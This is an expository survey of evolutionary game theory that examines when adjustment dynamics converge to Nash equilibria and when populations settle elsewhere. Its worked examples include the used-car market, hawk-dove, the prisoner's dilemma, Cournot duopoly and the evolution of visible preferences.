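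In every contractive game with differentiable payoffs, paths from any starting point converge to the set of Nash equilibria under the best-response, Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. For the replicator dynamic, convergence requires a strictly contractive game and a starting point where every strategy used in the equilibrium is present. Sandholm describes global convergence under other imitative processes as an open question.

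A game without own-population effects can be contractive only in the borderline case, where the sum is always zero. The used-car market is such a case because the effects between buyers and sellers cancel. Paths circle its mixed equilibrium under the replicator dynamic but all converge to it under the Smith dynamic.

This can be checked directly. If x and y are the deviations from one half in the shares of inspectors and honest sellers, the Smith dynamic is

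dx/dt = −y − 2x|y|
dy/dt = x − 2y|x|.

The terms −y and x by themselves would carry the market around a circle. The other terms pull it inwards, and the squared distance from the centre changes at rate

−4|xy|(|x| + |y|).

This is negative unless x or y is zero, and no path stays on those lines except at the centre. Convergence is slow because the pull weakens faster than the deviation shrinks. A deviation of 10 percentage points takes about 12 time units to halve, and the next halving takes about 24.

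The mixed equilibrium of two-population hawk-dove gets no such help, because that game is not contractive.

### Why Friedman's spiral is still possible

In Friedman's second counterexample, an order compatible process spirals away from the ESS, at which all strategies have equal shares. The game is strictly contractive because its payoffs are linear and its regular ESS uses every strategy, so the best-response, Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics all converge to the ESS from any starting point. From the point where Friedman's spiral begins, the best-response dynamic reaches the ESS in less than one unit of time.

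The processes differ in how they react when one strategy's payoff overtakes another's. Friedman's process delays each change of direction, which order compatibility allows because it requires the better strategy to grow faster but not by any particular amount. Under the Smith dynamic, the flow between two strategies shrinks to zero as their payoffs approach each other, and reverses when their ranking does. The best-response dynamic reacts even more sharply, although it ignores the size of payoff differences. When a new strategy becomes the best reply, everyone who switches adopts it, and the previous best reply immediately starts to shrink.

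Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a process that satisfies both of Sandholm's conditions, including Nash stationarity, but still has persistent cycles in standard rock-paper-scissors. As in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, people switch to strategies that earn more than the average. But they become much less willing to switch to rock when scissors, which rock beats, is earning well, and likewise for the other two strategies. This dependence on another strategy's payoff pushes paths outwards.

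Hofbauer and Sandholm exclude this with a condition they call integrability. Whenever payoffs change and then return to their starting values, the switching rates multiplied by the changes in payoffs must sum to zero over the whole loop. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes the population move inwards on average over each circuit. Separable rates always satisfy the condition because each depends on only one strategy's payoff.

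In *Riemannian game dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2018) instead require that the population always move in the direction that maximises the gain Σ fᵢFᵢ minus a quadratic penalty on movement, which may vary from state to state. If the penalty for changing a strategy's share is inversely proportional to that share, the result is the replicator dynamic. If the penalty is the same at every state, the result is Friedman's linear dynamic while all strategies are in use. Other penalties can make it easier to switch between similar strategies, such as two routes that share most of their roads. A regular ESS at which every strategy is in use is stable under all these processes.

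The projection dynamic, the version with equal costs everywhere, differs from Friedman's at the edges because unused strategies can return. In the used-car market, Friedman's linear dynamic could leave everyone at the corner with no inspection and no cheating. Under the projection dynamic, cheating reappears at once. After one unit of time, half the sellers cheat and buyers begin to inspect again. The market then enters a circle that just touches all four edges of the square. The rest points of the projection dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria, but the market doesn't reach one.

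### Should stability be defined on payoffs or on motion?

Joosten (2010), in *Paul Samuelson’s critique and equilibrium concepts in evolutionary game theory*, objects to defining an ESS from payoffs and then looking for processes that make it stable. Paul Samuelson argued against Hicks that stability is a property of how prices move and should be analysed by studying that movement. Joosten applies the same principle to evolutionary games.

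Joosten's own definition, the evolutionarily stable equilibrium of 1996, requires the straight-line distance to the state to fall along every nearby path, so such a state is asymptotically stable whatever the process. This requirement is stricter than stability. In the marketplace example with b = 4 and c = 0.2, the even split is stable under the replicator dynamic, although some paths first move away from it. Joosten later proposed a generalised version, which requires only that the distance fall by one suitable measure. The even split meets this definition when distance is measured by x² + 20y², the same weights that made it a Taylor ESS. But the generalised version comes close to restating asymptotic stability, since any state with a stable linear approximation has such a measure.

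Researchers can apply a definition based on motion only when they know the adjustment process. Payoffs are often easier to observe than the rules by which people revise their choices, and Sandholm argues that researchers can't expect to know those rules precisely. A static test is then useful if it gives the right answer for a whole family of rules. Friedman doubted that ESS could do this, but Sandholm's and Cressman's theorems together show that a regular ESS in one population, or a regular Taylor ESS in several, is stable under most of the processes that economists use.

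The static test is only a sufficient condition, though. The used-car market's mixed equilibrium fails it, yet attracts every path if buyers and sellers follow the Smith dynamic. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, add that an ESS can resist invasion without being a state that the population is likely to reach. They recommend studying the dynamics alongside the static concepts, even in biology, where ESS is the standard tool.

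## Adjustment rules whose stable states are not Nash

Friedman's theorem covers only processes that are compatible with the game's payoffs. People may follow other sensible rules, such as leaving an activity that disappoints them without checking the alternatives, choosing the better option only most of the time, or judging a strategy on a few trials. Under such rules, a population can return to a state after every small shock even though many of its members would earn more by switching strategies.

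### Leaving without looking

Friedman himself gives an example, adapted from a migration model that James Friedman (a different economist) and Robert Rosenthal published in 1986 to explain why laboratory markets depart from Nash equilibrium. Members of two populations meet, and both sides face the same money payoffs:

| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |

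Let p and q be the shares of the first and second populations that use strategy 1. In the first population, strategy 1 earns 4(1 − q) and strategy 2 earns 12q. These payoffs are equal when q = ¼, so the game has a mixed Nash equilibrium at p = q = ¼, where everyone earns 3. It also has two strict Nash equilibria, in which one population uses strategy 1 and the other uses strategy 2.

People leave a strategy at a rate equal to 12, the highest payoff in the table, minus what they currently earn. They then take up the other strategy, whatever it pays. The first population therefore follows

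dp/dt = −p(8 + 4q) + (1 − p)(12 − 12q),

and the second follows the same equation with p and q exchanged.

At the mixed Nash equilibrium, everyone leaves at rate 9. But three quarters of the people use strategy 2, so more of them leave it than join it, and strategy 1 grows. When p = q, the equation becomes

dp/dt = 8p² − 32p + 12,

which is zero at p = 2 − √2.5, or about 0.42. Strategy 1 then earns 2.3 and strategy 2 earns 5.0. The 42 per cent who use strategy 1 leave at rate 9.7 and the other 58 per cent leave at rate 7.0, so the two flows balance.

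This state is stable. Subtracting one population's equation from the other's gives d(p − q)/dt = −8(p − q), so any difference dies out. Once the shares are equal, they rise if they are below 0.42 and fall if they are above it. Every path therefore converges to this state. The strict Nash equilibria are not even rest points. When the first population uses strategy 1 and the second uses strategy 2, members of the first earn 4 and would earn 0 by switching, yet they still leave strategy 1 at rate 8.

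### Noisy best responses

In the logit model, people know what each strategy earns but choose with some randomness. Someone reconsidering their choice picks each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures this randomness. When η is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best strategy, and when η is very large, they choose each strategy with nearly equal probability.

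A game from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998) shows the effect. Members of one population meet in pairs:

| Own strategy | Against a | Against b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 1 |

If α is the share who play a, the advantage of a over b is 3 − 4α. The only Nash equilibrium is at α = 0.75, and it is stable under every compatible process, as in single-population hawk-dove. At this state, however, both strategies earn the same, so people who choose by the logit rule pick each with probability one half. The share of a must then fall. It comes to rest where a is better by just enough to make people choose it as often as others already use it:

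ln[α/(1 − α)] = (3 − 4α)/η.

The solution is about 0.73 when η = 0.1, 0.66 when η = 0.5 and 0.62 when η = 1. Each of these states attracts all paths, because as a's share rises, a smaller fraction of those who reconsider choose it.

Noise can also remove an equilibrium. In the earlier coordination game, both players earn 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. With η = 0.25, there are two stable states, one where nearly everyone chooses B and one where about 98 per cent choose A. With η = 1, the only stable state has about 80 per cent choosing B. Osawa (2026) notes in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* that a logit equilibrium never has everyone using the same strategy, because the rule gives every strategy a positive probability. Even a strict Nash equilibrium therefore shifts, though only slightly if the noise is small.

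### Trying each strategy and keeping the best

Osborne and Rubinstein used their game to study people who know much less. A newcomer to a town may try each road to work once and then stick to the fastest, without knowing how other drivers choose. In the game, a newcomer tries action *a* against one random opponent and action *b* against another, then always plays whichever did better.

Strategy b wins this comparison only if both opponents play a, in which case b earns 3 and a earns 2. This happens with probability α². If newcomers replace existing members at rate 1, then

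dα/dt = 1 − α² − α.

The right-hand side falls as α rises and is zero at α = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62, so all paths converge to this state. There, a earns 2.76 on average and b earns 2.24, but 38 per cent of newcomers still choose b because their two trials happened to favour it.

More trials help, but slowly. If newcomers try each strategy k times, a wins when more than a quarter of the 2k opponents play b. Splitting ties evenly gives these stable states:

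| Trials of each strategy | Share playing a | Average advantage of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The stable state never reaches 0.75, because both strategies earn the same at that point and each wins about half the comparisons. Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if the rest points of this rule converge as the number of trials grows, their limit is a Nash equilibrium.

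Their model was static, and they looked for shares that newcomers' choices would reproduce. In *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Sethi turned the model into an adjustment process, so that one can ask which of these shares are stable.

### Stable use of dominated strategies

A strategy can survive these trials even if another strategy does better against every opponent. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books. Each values their own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3 apiece, and decides how many to give away with no promise of anything in return. Keeping both books is always best, so both people giving nothing is a strict Nash equilibrium.

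The state in which everyone gives nothing is nevertheless unstable if newcomers try each strategy once. Suppose a small fraction ε of people give something away. A newcomer who meets one of them gets at least 4 when trying "give one" and at least 3 when trying "give both". Trying "give nothing" almost always yields 2. Each generous strategy therefore gives the best result with probability about ε, so about 2ε of newcomers become givers and the practice spreads. Osborne and Rubinstein found another rest point, at which about 52 per cent give nothing, 28 per cent give one book and 20 per cent give both. Linearising the process around this point shows that the point is asymptotically stable.

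The outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is more sensitive to the number of trials. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Let c be the share of cooperators. If newcomers try each strategy once, cooperation earns more only if they meet a cooperator when cooperating and a defector when defecting. This happens with probability c(1 − c), so dc/dt = c(1 − c) − c = −c², and cooperation dies out.

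Suppose a newcomer tries each strategy twice and adopts the one with the higher total. Cooperating with one cooperator and one defector earns 3, while defecting against two defectors earns 2, so meeting a single cooperator can lead the newcomer to cooperate. When cooperators are rare, the probability of this is about twice their share of the population, so their share grows. If ties are split evenly, it settles at about 26 per cent, where cooperators earn 0.78 on average and defectors 2.04. With four trials of each strategy, cooperating with one cooperator and three defectors still earns 3, but defecting against four defectors earns 4, so universal defection becomes stable.

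Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) give the general result in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. The payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, g is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, and l is the loss from being exploited. With k ≥ 2 trials, universal defection is stable if l > 1/(k − 1) and unstable if l is smaller. If g and l are both below 1/(k − 1), all paths that start with both strategies in use converge to a state with 28 to 50 per cent cooperation. They compare this with an average cooperation rate of 37 per cent in 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot game, but acknowledge that noisy choice or concern for others could also explain that average.

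Cooperation can reach much higher levels in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, and the game ends when someone stops or the last turn has passed. In every Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, studied two populations whose members try every strategy once and adopt the one with the highest payoff, breaking ties in favour of stopping earliest. For games of three or more turns, they proved that paths starting near the state in which everyone stops at the first opportunity move away from it. At any other rest point, more than 96 per cent of matches reach one of the last five possible endings.

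For games of three to six turns, they also proved that there is exactly one such rest point and that it is asymptotically stable. At the rest point of the four-turn game, only 11 per cent of first movers stop at once. About 24 per cent of second movers never stop, even though stopping at the last turn would never earn them less.

Trying each strategy more times doesn't quickly restore the Nash prediction. With more than four trials of each strategy, immediate stopping becomes stable in the four-turn game, but Sandholm and colleagues estimated that with up to 100 trials it attracts less than 0.01 per cent of the state space. With 32 trials, 79 per cent of first movers still continue in the main stable state. With 50, 100 or 200 trials, their simulations settle into cycles, and even with 200 the share of first movers who continue varies between 16 and 45 per cent. Rest points close to Nash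 equilibria may therefore be poor predictions, because the population may never come to rest.

### Best replies to a small sample

People who know the payoffs can instead observe a few opponents and choose the best reply to what they saw. Friedman's learning rule for used-car buyers and sellers worked this way, with each person observing one opponent. Its stable state matched the Nash equilibrium only because that equilibrium happened to be an even split between strategies.

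With more varied samples, the rule can reverse the usual prediction for the two-population hawk-dove game. Suppose two doves earn 1 each, two hawks earn nothing, and a hawk who meets a dove earns 1.2 and leaves the dove with 0.8. Hawks earn more than doves if fewer than 20 per cent of their opponents are hawks, so the mixed Nash equilibrium has 20 per cent hawks in each population. Every compatible process moves the populations away from this equilibrium, toward a state where one population is all hawks and the other is all doves.

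Now suppose that 70 per cent of newcomers observe one opponent and 30 per cent observe four. In either case, a newcomer becomes a hawk only if the sample contains no hawks. If x and y are the shares of hawks, then

dx/dt = 0.7(1 − y) + 0.3(1 − y)⁴ − x,

and y follows the same equation with x and y exchanged. The populations no longer remain at the state with hawks on one side and doves on the other. If a fraction ε of each side deviates, about 1.9ε of newcomers on the hawks' side see a hawk and become doves, while about 0.7ε on the doves' side see only a dove and become hawks. The product of 1.9 and 0.7 exceeds 1, so the deviations reinforce each other and grow. From every starting point except the two pure equilibria, both populations converge to about 43 per cent hawks. Doves then earn 0.91 and hawks 0.68.

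The earlier theorem that mixed states cannot attract when populations play only each other concerned the replicator dynamic, so this stable mixture doesn't contradict it. Under the replicator dynamic, the log ratios of a population's shares change at rates that depend only on the other population. Here the term −x, which represents turnover, pulls each population towards the choices of its newcomers.

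Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, derived the general form of this product condition. They also showed that if everyone observes the same number of opponents, at least two, the populations almost always end up at a pure equilibrium. If sample sizes differ, equal shares of hawks in both populations can be stable, even if most people know the true shares. If newcomers instead compare the payoffs from their own trials, such states are stable under broader conditions, including some in which everyone uses the same small sample size.

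The same holds for coordination games. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, proved that mixed rest points are unstable if all newcomers in a single population observe the same number of opponents, again at least two. But take the coordination game above, in which B pays 2 and A pays 1, and suppose that 45 per cent of newcomers know the true shares and 55 per cent observe two opponents. Those who observe two choose B if they see it even once. If s is the share choosing B and it is below one third, informed newcomers choose A, so

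ds/dt = 0.55(2s − s²) − s.

The population settles at s = 0.18, where A earns 0.82 and B earns 0.36. Everyone choosing A is a strict Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable because the people with small samples overreact to the first few who choose B. Everyone choosing B is still stable.

Such mistakes can persist if inexperienced people keep arriving. Arigapudi and colleagues give the example of first-time house buyers who deal with professional investors. Mistakes can also persist because people often overestimate how well a small sample represents a population, so they see little need for a larger one.

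Osawa combines small samples with logit choice. If each person observes one opponent, any population game has a single equilibrium, and it attracts every path. For large samples, the equilibrium is approximately a logit equilibrium of a game with altered payoffs, in which a strategy gets a bonus if its estimated payoff varies more than those of the alternatives.

### Why imitation is different

Pure imitation also produces rest points that aren't Nash, but they are unstable. In imitation models such as the one in *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025), nobody can copy a better strategy while it is unused, but it spreads if a small shock introduces it.

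Logit and sampling rules lead to states that aren't Nash even when every strategy is in use. If a shock moves the population to the Nash equilibrium, the rule moves it away again.

Imitation has this advantage only if people respond to average payoffs, or copy with a probability proportional to the difference between two payoffs, which has the same effect on average. Suppose instead that members of the population in Osborne and Rubinstein's game compare their latest payoff with that of one other person and always copy the higher earner. An a-player beats a b-player with probability 1 − α² and loses with probability α², so

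dα/dt = α(1 − α)(1 − 2α²).

The stable share of a is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, instead of 0.75. This rule depends only on how often a strategy wins, not on the size of the win.

### Can a new fitness function rescue the theorem?

Friedman did not regard the migration example as an exception to his theorem. He argued that the money payoffs were not a fitness function, because migration itself affects whether a strategy survives: the more people use a strategy, the more leave it. He therefore replaced each strategy's payoff with

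share × (payoff − 12),

which is minus the number of people leaving the strategy per unit of time. The difference between the two new fitness values is exactly dp/dt, so the process is compatible with them. At the stable state, both strategies have a fitness of about −4.05, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the new game.

The objection to this method is that it can make any adjustment process weak compatible. If each strategy's fitness fᵢ is defined as Fᵢ, the rate at which its share changes, then Σ fᵢFᵢ = Σ Fᵢ², which is positive whenever the population is moving. At a rest point, every strategy has a fitness of zero, so every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Even universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, an unstable rest point of the replicator dynamic, qualifies. If researchers may choose fitness in this way, the theorem can never fail, but it also can't show whether people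 are doing as well as they can.

Friedman's new function is less arbitrary than this, but it doesn't measure any individual's prospects. A person who uses strategy 1 abandons it at a rate of 12 minus their payoff, however many others use it. More people abandon a common strategy only because more people use it. In the used-car market, by contrast, his own-population effects represent real costs to individual buyers and sellers.

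A defender of the theorem can reply that fitness must be specified independently of the motion it is meant to explain. Friedman calls fitness the "objective survivability" of a strategy and requires a "properly specified" function, which suggests the same restriction. Researchers could first measure money, offspring or waiting time, then test whether strategies that do better by that measure gain share. Compatibility would then be an empirical claim that could be false. On this reading, the migration process is incompatible with the money payoffs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

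The logit model shows why payoffs must be measured independently. Its equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which each strategy earns an extra −η ln(share), which favours rare strategies. Osawa treats this term as a "virtual" payoff, a mathematical device, but notes that it can represent real crowding costs in a model of where households live. In Osborne and Rubinstein's game with η = 0.5, about 66 per cent would play a under either interpretation, so we have to measure payoffs to tell which is right. Someone who switches from b to a gains 0.34 if people are choosing noisily, but nothing if the crowding costs are real.

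## When success is not measured by the game's own payoffs

Logit and sampling rules can lead a population away from Nash equilibrium because people often choose a strategy that earns less than another. But a population can also settle away from it when the more successful strategy always spreads, if success differs from the payoff of someone who meets random members of a very large population.

### Getting ahead in a small population

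In a very large population, one member's change of strategy hardly affects the others' payoffs. In a small one, a member can do better relative to the others by reducing its own payoff, if doing so reduces theirs by more. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, called such behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks.

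Suppose that all n members use strategy s until one switches to s′. Strategy s is a finite-population ESS if the deviant doesn't earn more than those who still use s:

π(s | s′, s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, s, …, s).

Here π is a member's payoff, and the strategies after the bar are those of the other n − 1 members. Both sides are payoffs after the switch, whereas the Nash condition compares the deviant's payoff before and after it. Schaffer adds a second condition for resisting larger groups of mutants.

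Two competing firms show the difference. They have no costs, each can produce up to 6 units, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Outputs | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium when firms choose quantities, each firm produces 4. If one firm produces 4, the other earns x(8 − x) by producing x, which is largest at x = 4. If a firm switches to 6, its profit falls from 16 to 12, but its rival's falls from 16 to 8. If the rival then copies the more profitable firm, both produce 6 and earn nothing.

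When both firms produce 6, imitation reverses the opposite switch. A firm that cuts its output to 4 earns 8 instead of zero, but its rival now earns 12. If the firm then copies its rival, it returns to 6.

In general, if the firms produce x and y, the first firm's lead in profit is

(x − y)(12 − x − y) = x(12 − x) − y(12 − y).

This is largest at x = 6, whatever y is, so both firms producing 6 is a Nash equilibrium of a redefined game in which each firm tries to maximise its lead. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state the general rule, which they credit to Schaffer. In a symmetric two-player game, a strategy meets the condition above exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium in relative payoffs.

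Friedman's assumption of large populations changes the result. Suppose thousands of firms meet in random pairs, each pair in its own market, and nearly all of them produce 4. A firm that produces 6 still earns more than its rival, 12 against 8, but most firms in other markets earn 16. Firms that compare profits across all the markets will not copy the firm that produces 6, so the Cournot output of 4 is stable.

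### Imitation and the competitive output

Six units is also the competitive, or Walrasian, output, at which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) shows that, for any fixed number of firms, those that copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment all produce this output in the long run.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) gives a short proof that compares how many experiments it takes to leave each state. Without experiments, imitation continues until all firms produce the same amount. If two firms both produce q, which is below 6, and one experiments with 6, it earns (6 − q)² more than its rival, who then copies it. But if both produce 6, a firm that experiments with q alone earns (6 − q)² less than its rival, so leaving this competitive state takes two experiments at once.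 As experiments become rarer, two at once become so unlikely compared with one that the firms spend almost all their time at 6.

Schipper extends the result to other games, including contests for a prize and the use of a shared resource. *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations* (Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov, 2008) states that people in contests spend more than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

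In some small markets the conflict disappears. If firms set prices and the cheaper one serves all the customers, undercutting a rival's profitable price raises a firm's own profit and lowers the rival's, so it also raises the firm's relative profit. Guse and colleagues show that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide if every profitable switch from a uniform state either doesn't benefit the other players or affects the player who switches more than anyone else. Cutting output from 6 to 4 meets neither condition, because it raises the firm's own profit by 8 and its rival's by 12.

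The competitive result depends on firms having identical costs and short memories. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) shows that even a tiny difference in fixed costs can undo it. Suppose one of two firms receives an extra 1 per period regardless of output, and firms change output in steps of 0.1. If this firm cuts its output from 6 to 5.9, it earns 0.01 less than its rival from sales but still 0.99 more overall. The rival wrongly attributes this higher profit to the lower output and copies that output. Further cuts of this kind can bring both firms down to an output of 1.

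Firms with memory may also move away from the competitive output. A firm that raises its output from 4 to 6 sees its profit fall from 16 to 12, and it may switch back if it remembers the higher profit. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, found that with at least one period of memory, the long-run outputs cover the whole range from Cournot to competitive.

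People in experiments seem less sensitive to cost differences than the theory predicts. Apesteguia and colleagues had groups of three students choose outputs for 60 periods in a market where the Cournot output was 30 each and the competitive output was 40. The most common choice was 40, whether or not one student received a fixed bonus. But Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran a similar market for 1,200 periods in *From Imitation to Collusion*. Output approached the competitive level within 50 periods, then fell below the Cournot level as people learned that producing less was more profitable.

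### How small is small?

In the market above, each of n firms produces 12/(n + 1) at the Cournot equilibrium and 12/n at the competitive one. The difference is 2 units with two firms but only about 0.001 with a hundred. *Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability in large- and finite-population "playing the field" models* reports that the link between ESS and Nash equilibrium still holds approximately in finite populations when payoffs vary continuously enough.

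In hawk-dove with the earlier payoffs, Schaffer's condition implies that N animals play hawk with probability N/[2(N − 2)], or always if there are four or fewer. The probability is 62.5 per cent for ten animals and 51 per cent for a hundred. In the group of ten, an animal that switched to always playing dove would raise its payoff from about 0.22 to 0.375. But the others would also average 0.375, because one of their possible opponents would now never play hawk, so the dove would gain no advantage over them.

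Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, shows that the effect of finite size doesn't always disappear as the population grows. Suppose that residents and mutants both earn 2 against a resident, while against a mutant a resident earns 0 and another mutant earns −1. The residents' strategy is an ESS by the original definition. But a lone mutant never meets another mutant, so it always earns 2, while residents sometimes meet the mutant and average slightly less, however large the population is. The number of mutants settles at three, where both types earn the same.

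Three mutants in a million barely change the population's shares, so they hardly matter for Friedman's theorem. But if a second type of mutant appears and each type earns 1,000 against the other, the survivors of the first type help the newcomers to invade, and the two types can replace the residents together.

With several populations, relative payoffs make sense only within each population. As Guse and colleagues note, Schaffer's condition compares different players' payoffs, so it needs a symmetric game. A seller, for example, can copy a more profitable seller but gains nothing by comparing its profit with a buyer's.

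### When like meets like

In another model, the population is again large, but meetings aren't random. With probability r, each individual meets someone who uses the same strategy, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This assortment may arise because relatives live near one another or people choose similar partners.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a defector earns 5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. If c is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs are

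3[r + (1 − r)c] for a cooperator, and
1 + 4(1 − r)c for a defector.

The cooperators' advantage is therefore 3r − 1 − (1 − r)c. A few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if r exceeds ⅓, and a population of cooperators resists defectors if r exceeds ½. Between these values, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the stable state has one third cooperators, and everyone averages 1.8.

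If helping lowers the helper's payoff by C and raises the partner's by B, universal helping is stable when rB > C, where r measures how closely the partners are related. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule.

Friedman's theorem allows payoffs to depend on the population state in any smooth way, so it covers this model if the fitness function includes assortment. Universal cooperation at r = 0.6 is a Nash equilibrium under that fitness function, because cooperators earn 3 and a rare defector averages 2.6. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself, because a player could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator. The model replaces random matching with assortment. Random matching is usually assumed when deriving a fitness function from a two-player game, but the theorem doesn't require it.

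With assortment, whether cooperators could do better by defecting depends on what switching involves. If an animal inherits a tendency to defect, its relatives probably share it, so the animal meets more defectors. But a person who defects just once might still meet a cooperator. Skyrms (2002) connects assortment with *The Logic of Decision*, in which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey evaluates an act by what is likely to happen given that one performs it. This approach suits inherited strategies well because animals that defect do tend to meet other defectors.

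For individuals who may randomise, a rare mutant that plays x among residents who play y earns

(1 − r)u(x, y) + r u(x, x).

A strategy can resist all mutants only if it is a best reply to itself in the game with these payoffs. One of Friedman's assumptions does fail here, because a mutant that randomises tends to meet others that randomise in the same way, so its payoff is no longer the weighted average of the payoffs to its pure strategies.

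Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, derived the same formula as a description of people's preferences. They let selection act on preferences that others can't observe and found that a mixture of self-interest and morality is stable. The first term is a person's own payoff, and the second is what that person would earn if the other player acted the same way. The stable weight on the second term equals r, so pure self-interest is stable when meetings are random.

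Suppose pairs of firms from a large population face the market described above. With assortment r, the stable output is 12/(3 + r). It is 4 when r is zero, as at the Cournot equilibrium, and falls to 3 when r is one, the output that maximises the two firms' joint profit. Measuring success in relative terms in a small market has the opposite effect, raising output to 6.

Defining fitness by the observed motion makes the theorem empty, but neither of these redefinitions does, because researchers can count the firms in a market and measure who meets whom before they look at which strategies spread.

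### Preferences that others can see

Alger and Weibull's model takes the indirect evolutionary approach. People choose whatever best satisfies their own preferences, while material payoffs, such as money or offspring, determine which preferences spread. If others can see a person's preferences, a change in those preferences can change how the others behave.

Suppose everyone in the prisoner's dilemma defects and earns 1. A few mutants arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any behaviour satisfies them. They defect against residents, earning 1, but recognise one another and cooperate, earning 3. Residents always earn 1, so the mutants earn more on average and spread. The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion in 1990 as a "secret handshake".

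Cooperation can also be stable in the same game. Suppose residents are willing to cooperate only if they are certain that the other person will. They cooperate with one another and earn 3. Residents defect against any mutant who might defect, so that mutant earns at most 1 against them. A mutant who always cooperates with residents earns at most 3, and mutants who meet one another average at most 3. No mutant does better than the residents, even though material self-interest would favour defecting against anyone sure to cooperate.

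Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied one population in which any preferences may arise and each person observes the opponent's preferences with probability p. When p = 1, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. When p = 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Opponents cannot respond to preferences they cannot see, so a mutant who maximises material payoffs can gain by playing any better reply.

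Even a small chance of recognition can undermine an inefficient equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, let mutants cooperate only when they recognise another mutant, which each does independently with probability p. When two mutants meet, their average payoff is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This exceeds the residents' payoff of 1 for every positive p. At p = 0.1, it is 1.29. Universal defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, but it is stable only when p is zero.

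### Buyers and sellers with their own preferences

Tu and Juang extended this approach to several populations, each with its own strategies, preferences and material payoffs. They used a criterion like Cressman's, under which mutants fail if they earn less than residents in at least one population. When everyone can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could earn more without someone else earning less. Several types of preference may coexist within a population, but each population's payoff must be the same for every combination of types.

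The used-car market has only one Nash equilibrium, where buyers and sellers average 2.5. If buyers don't inspect and sellers are honest, buyers earn 4 and sellers 3. Mutant buyers and sellers who recognise one another can trade this way while otherwise behaving like the residents. Both groups of mutants gain, so the Nash equilibrium isn't stable when preferences are visible.

Honest trade without inspection can be stable instead. Suppose sellers prefer to be honest, and buyers will skip inspection only when they are certain the seller is honest. A seller who might cheat then faces inspection and earns at most 2. Buyers already earn 4, the most they can earn in this market. If mutants enter both populations, mutant sellers can earn more than 3 only at the expense of mutant buyers. The outcome isn't Nash in material payoffs, since a seller would earn 4 by cheating a buyer who didn't inspect,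 but buyers do inspect when they can see that a seller wants to cheat.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the residents' preferences. It is also an equilibrium in the choice of preferences, because no single mutant with different preferences earns more. Friedman assumed that selection acts on strategies and that payoffs depend only on the share of people using each one. Here selection acts on preferences, and the same action may earn different amounts depending on what others know about the person taking it.

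Tu and Juang proved that, for two populations, every strict Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto efficient is stable, whatever the probability of observing preferences. This is no longer true for three populations. In a three-player counterexample, any player who deviates alone loses heavily, and all three lose heavily if they deviate together. If only players 1 and 2 deviate, player 1 gains 2 and player 2 loses 1. Likewise, if only players 2 and 3 deviate, player 2 gains 2 and player 3 loses 1, and if only players 3 and 1 deviate, player 3 gains 2 and player 1 loses 1.

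Mutants in all three populations can exploit this by deviating only when exactly two of them meet. If the three mutant groups are equally common, each mutant gains 2 about as often as it loses 1, so all three spread. Tu and Juang's sufficient condition, strict union Nash equilibrium, excludes such cases by requiring any group of players that deviates to earn less in total than before.

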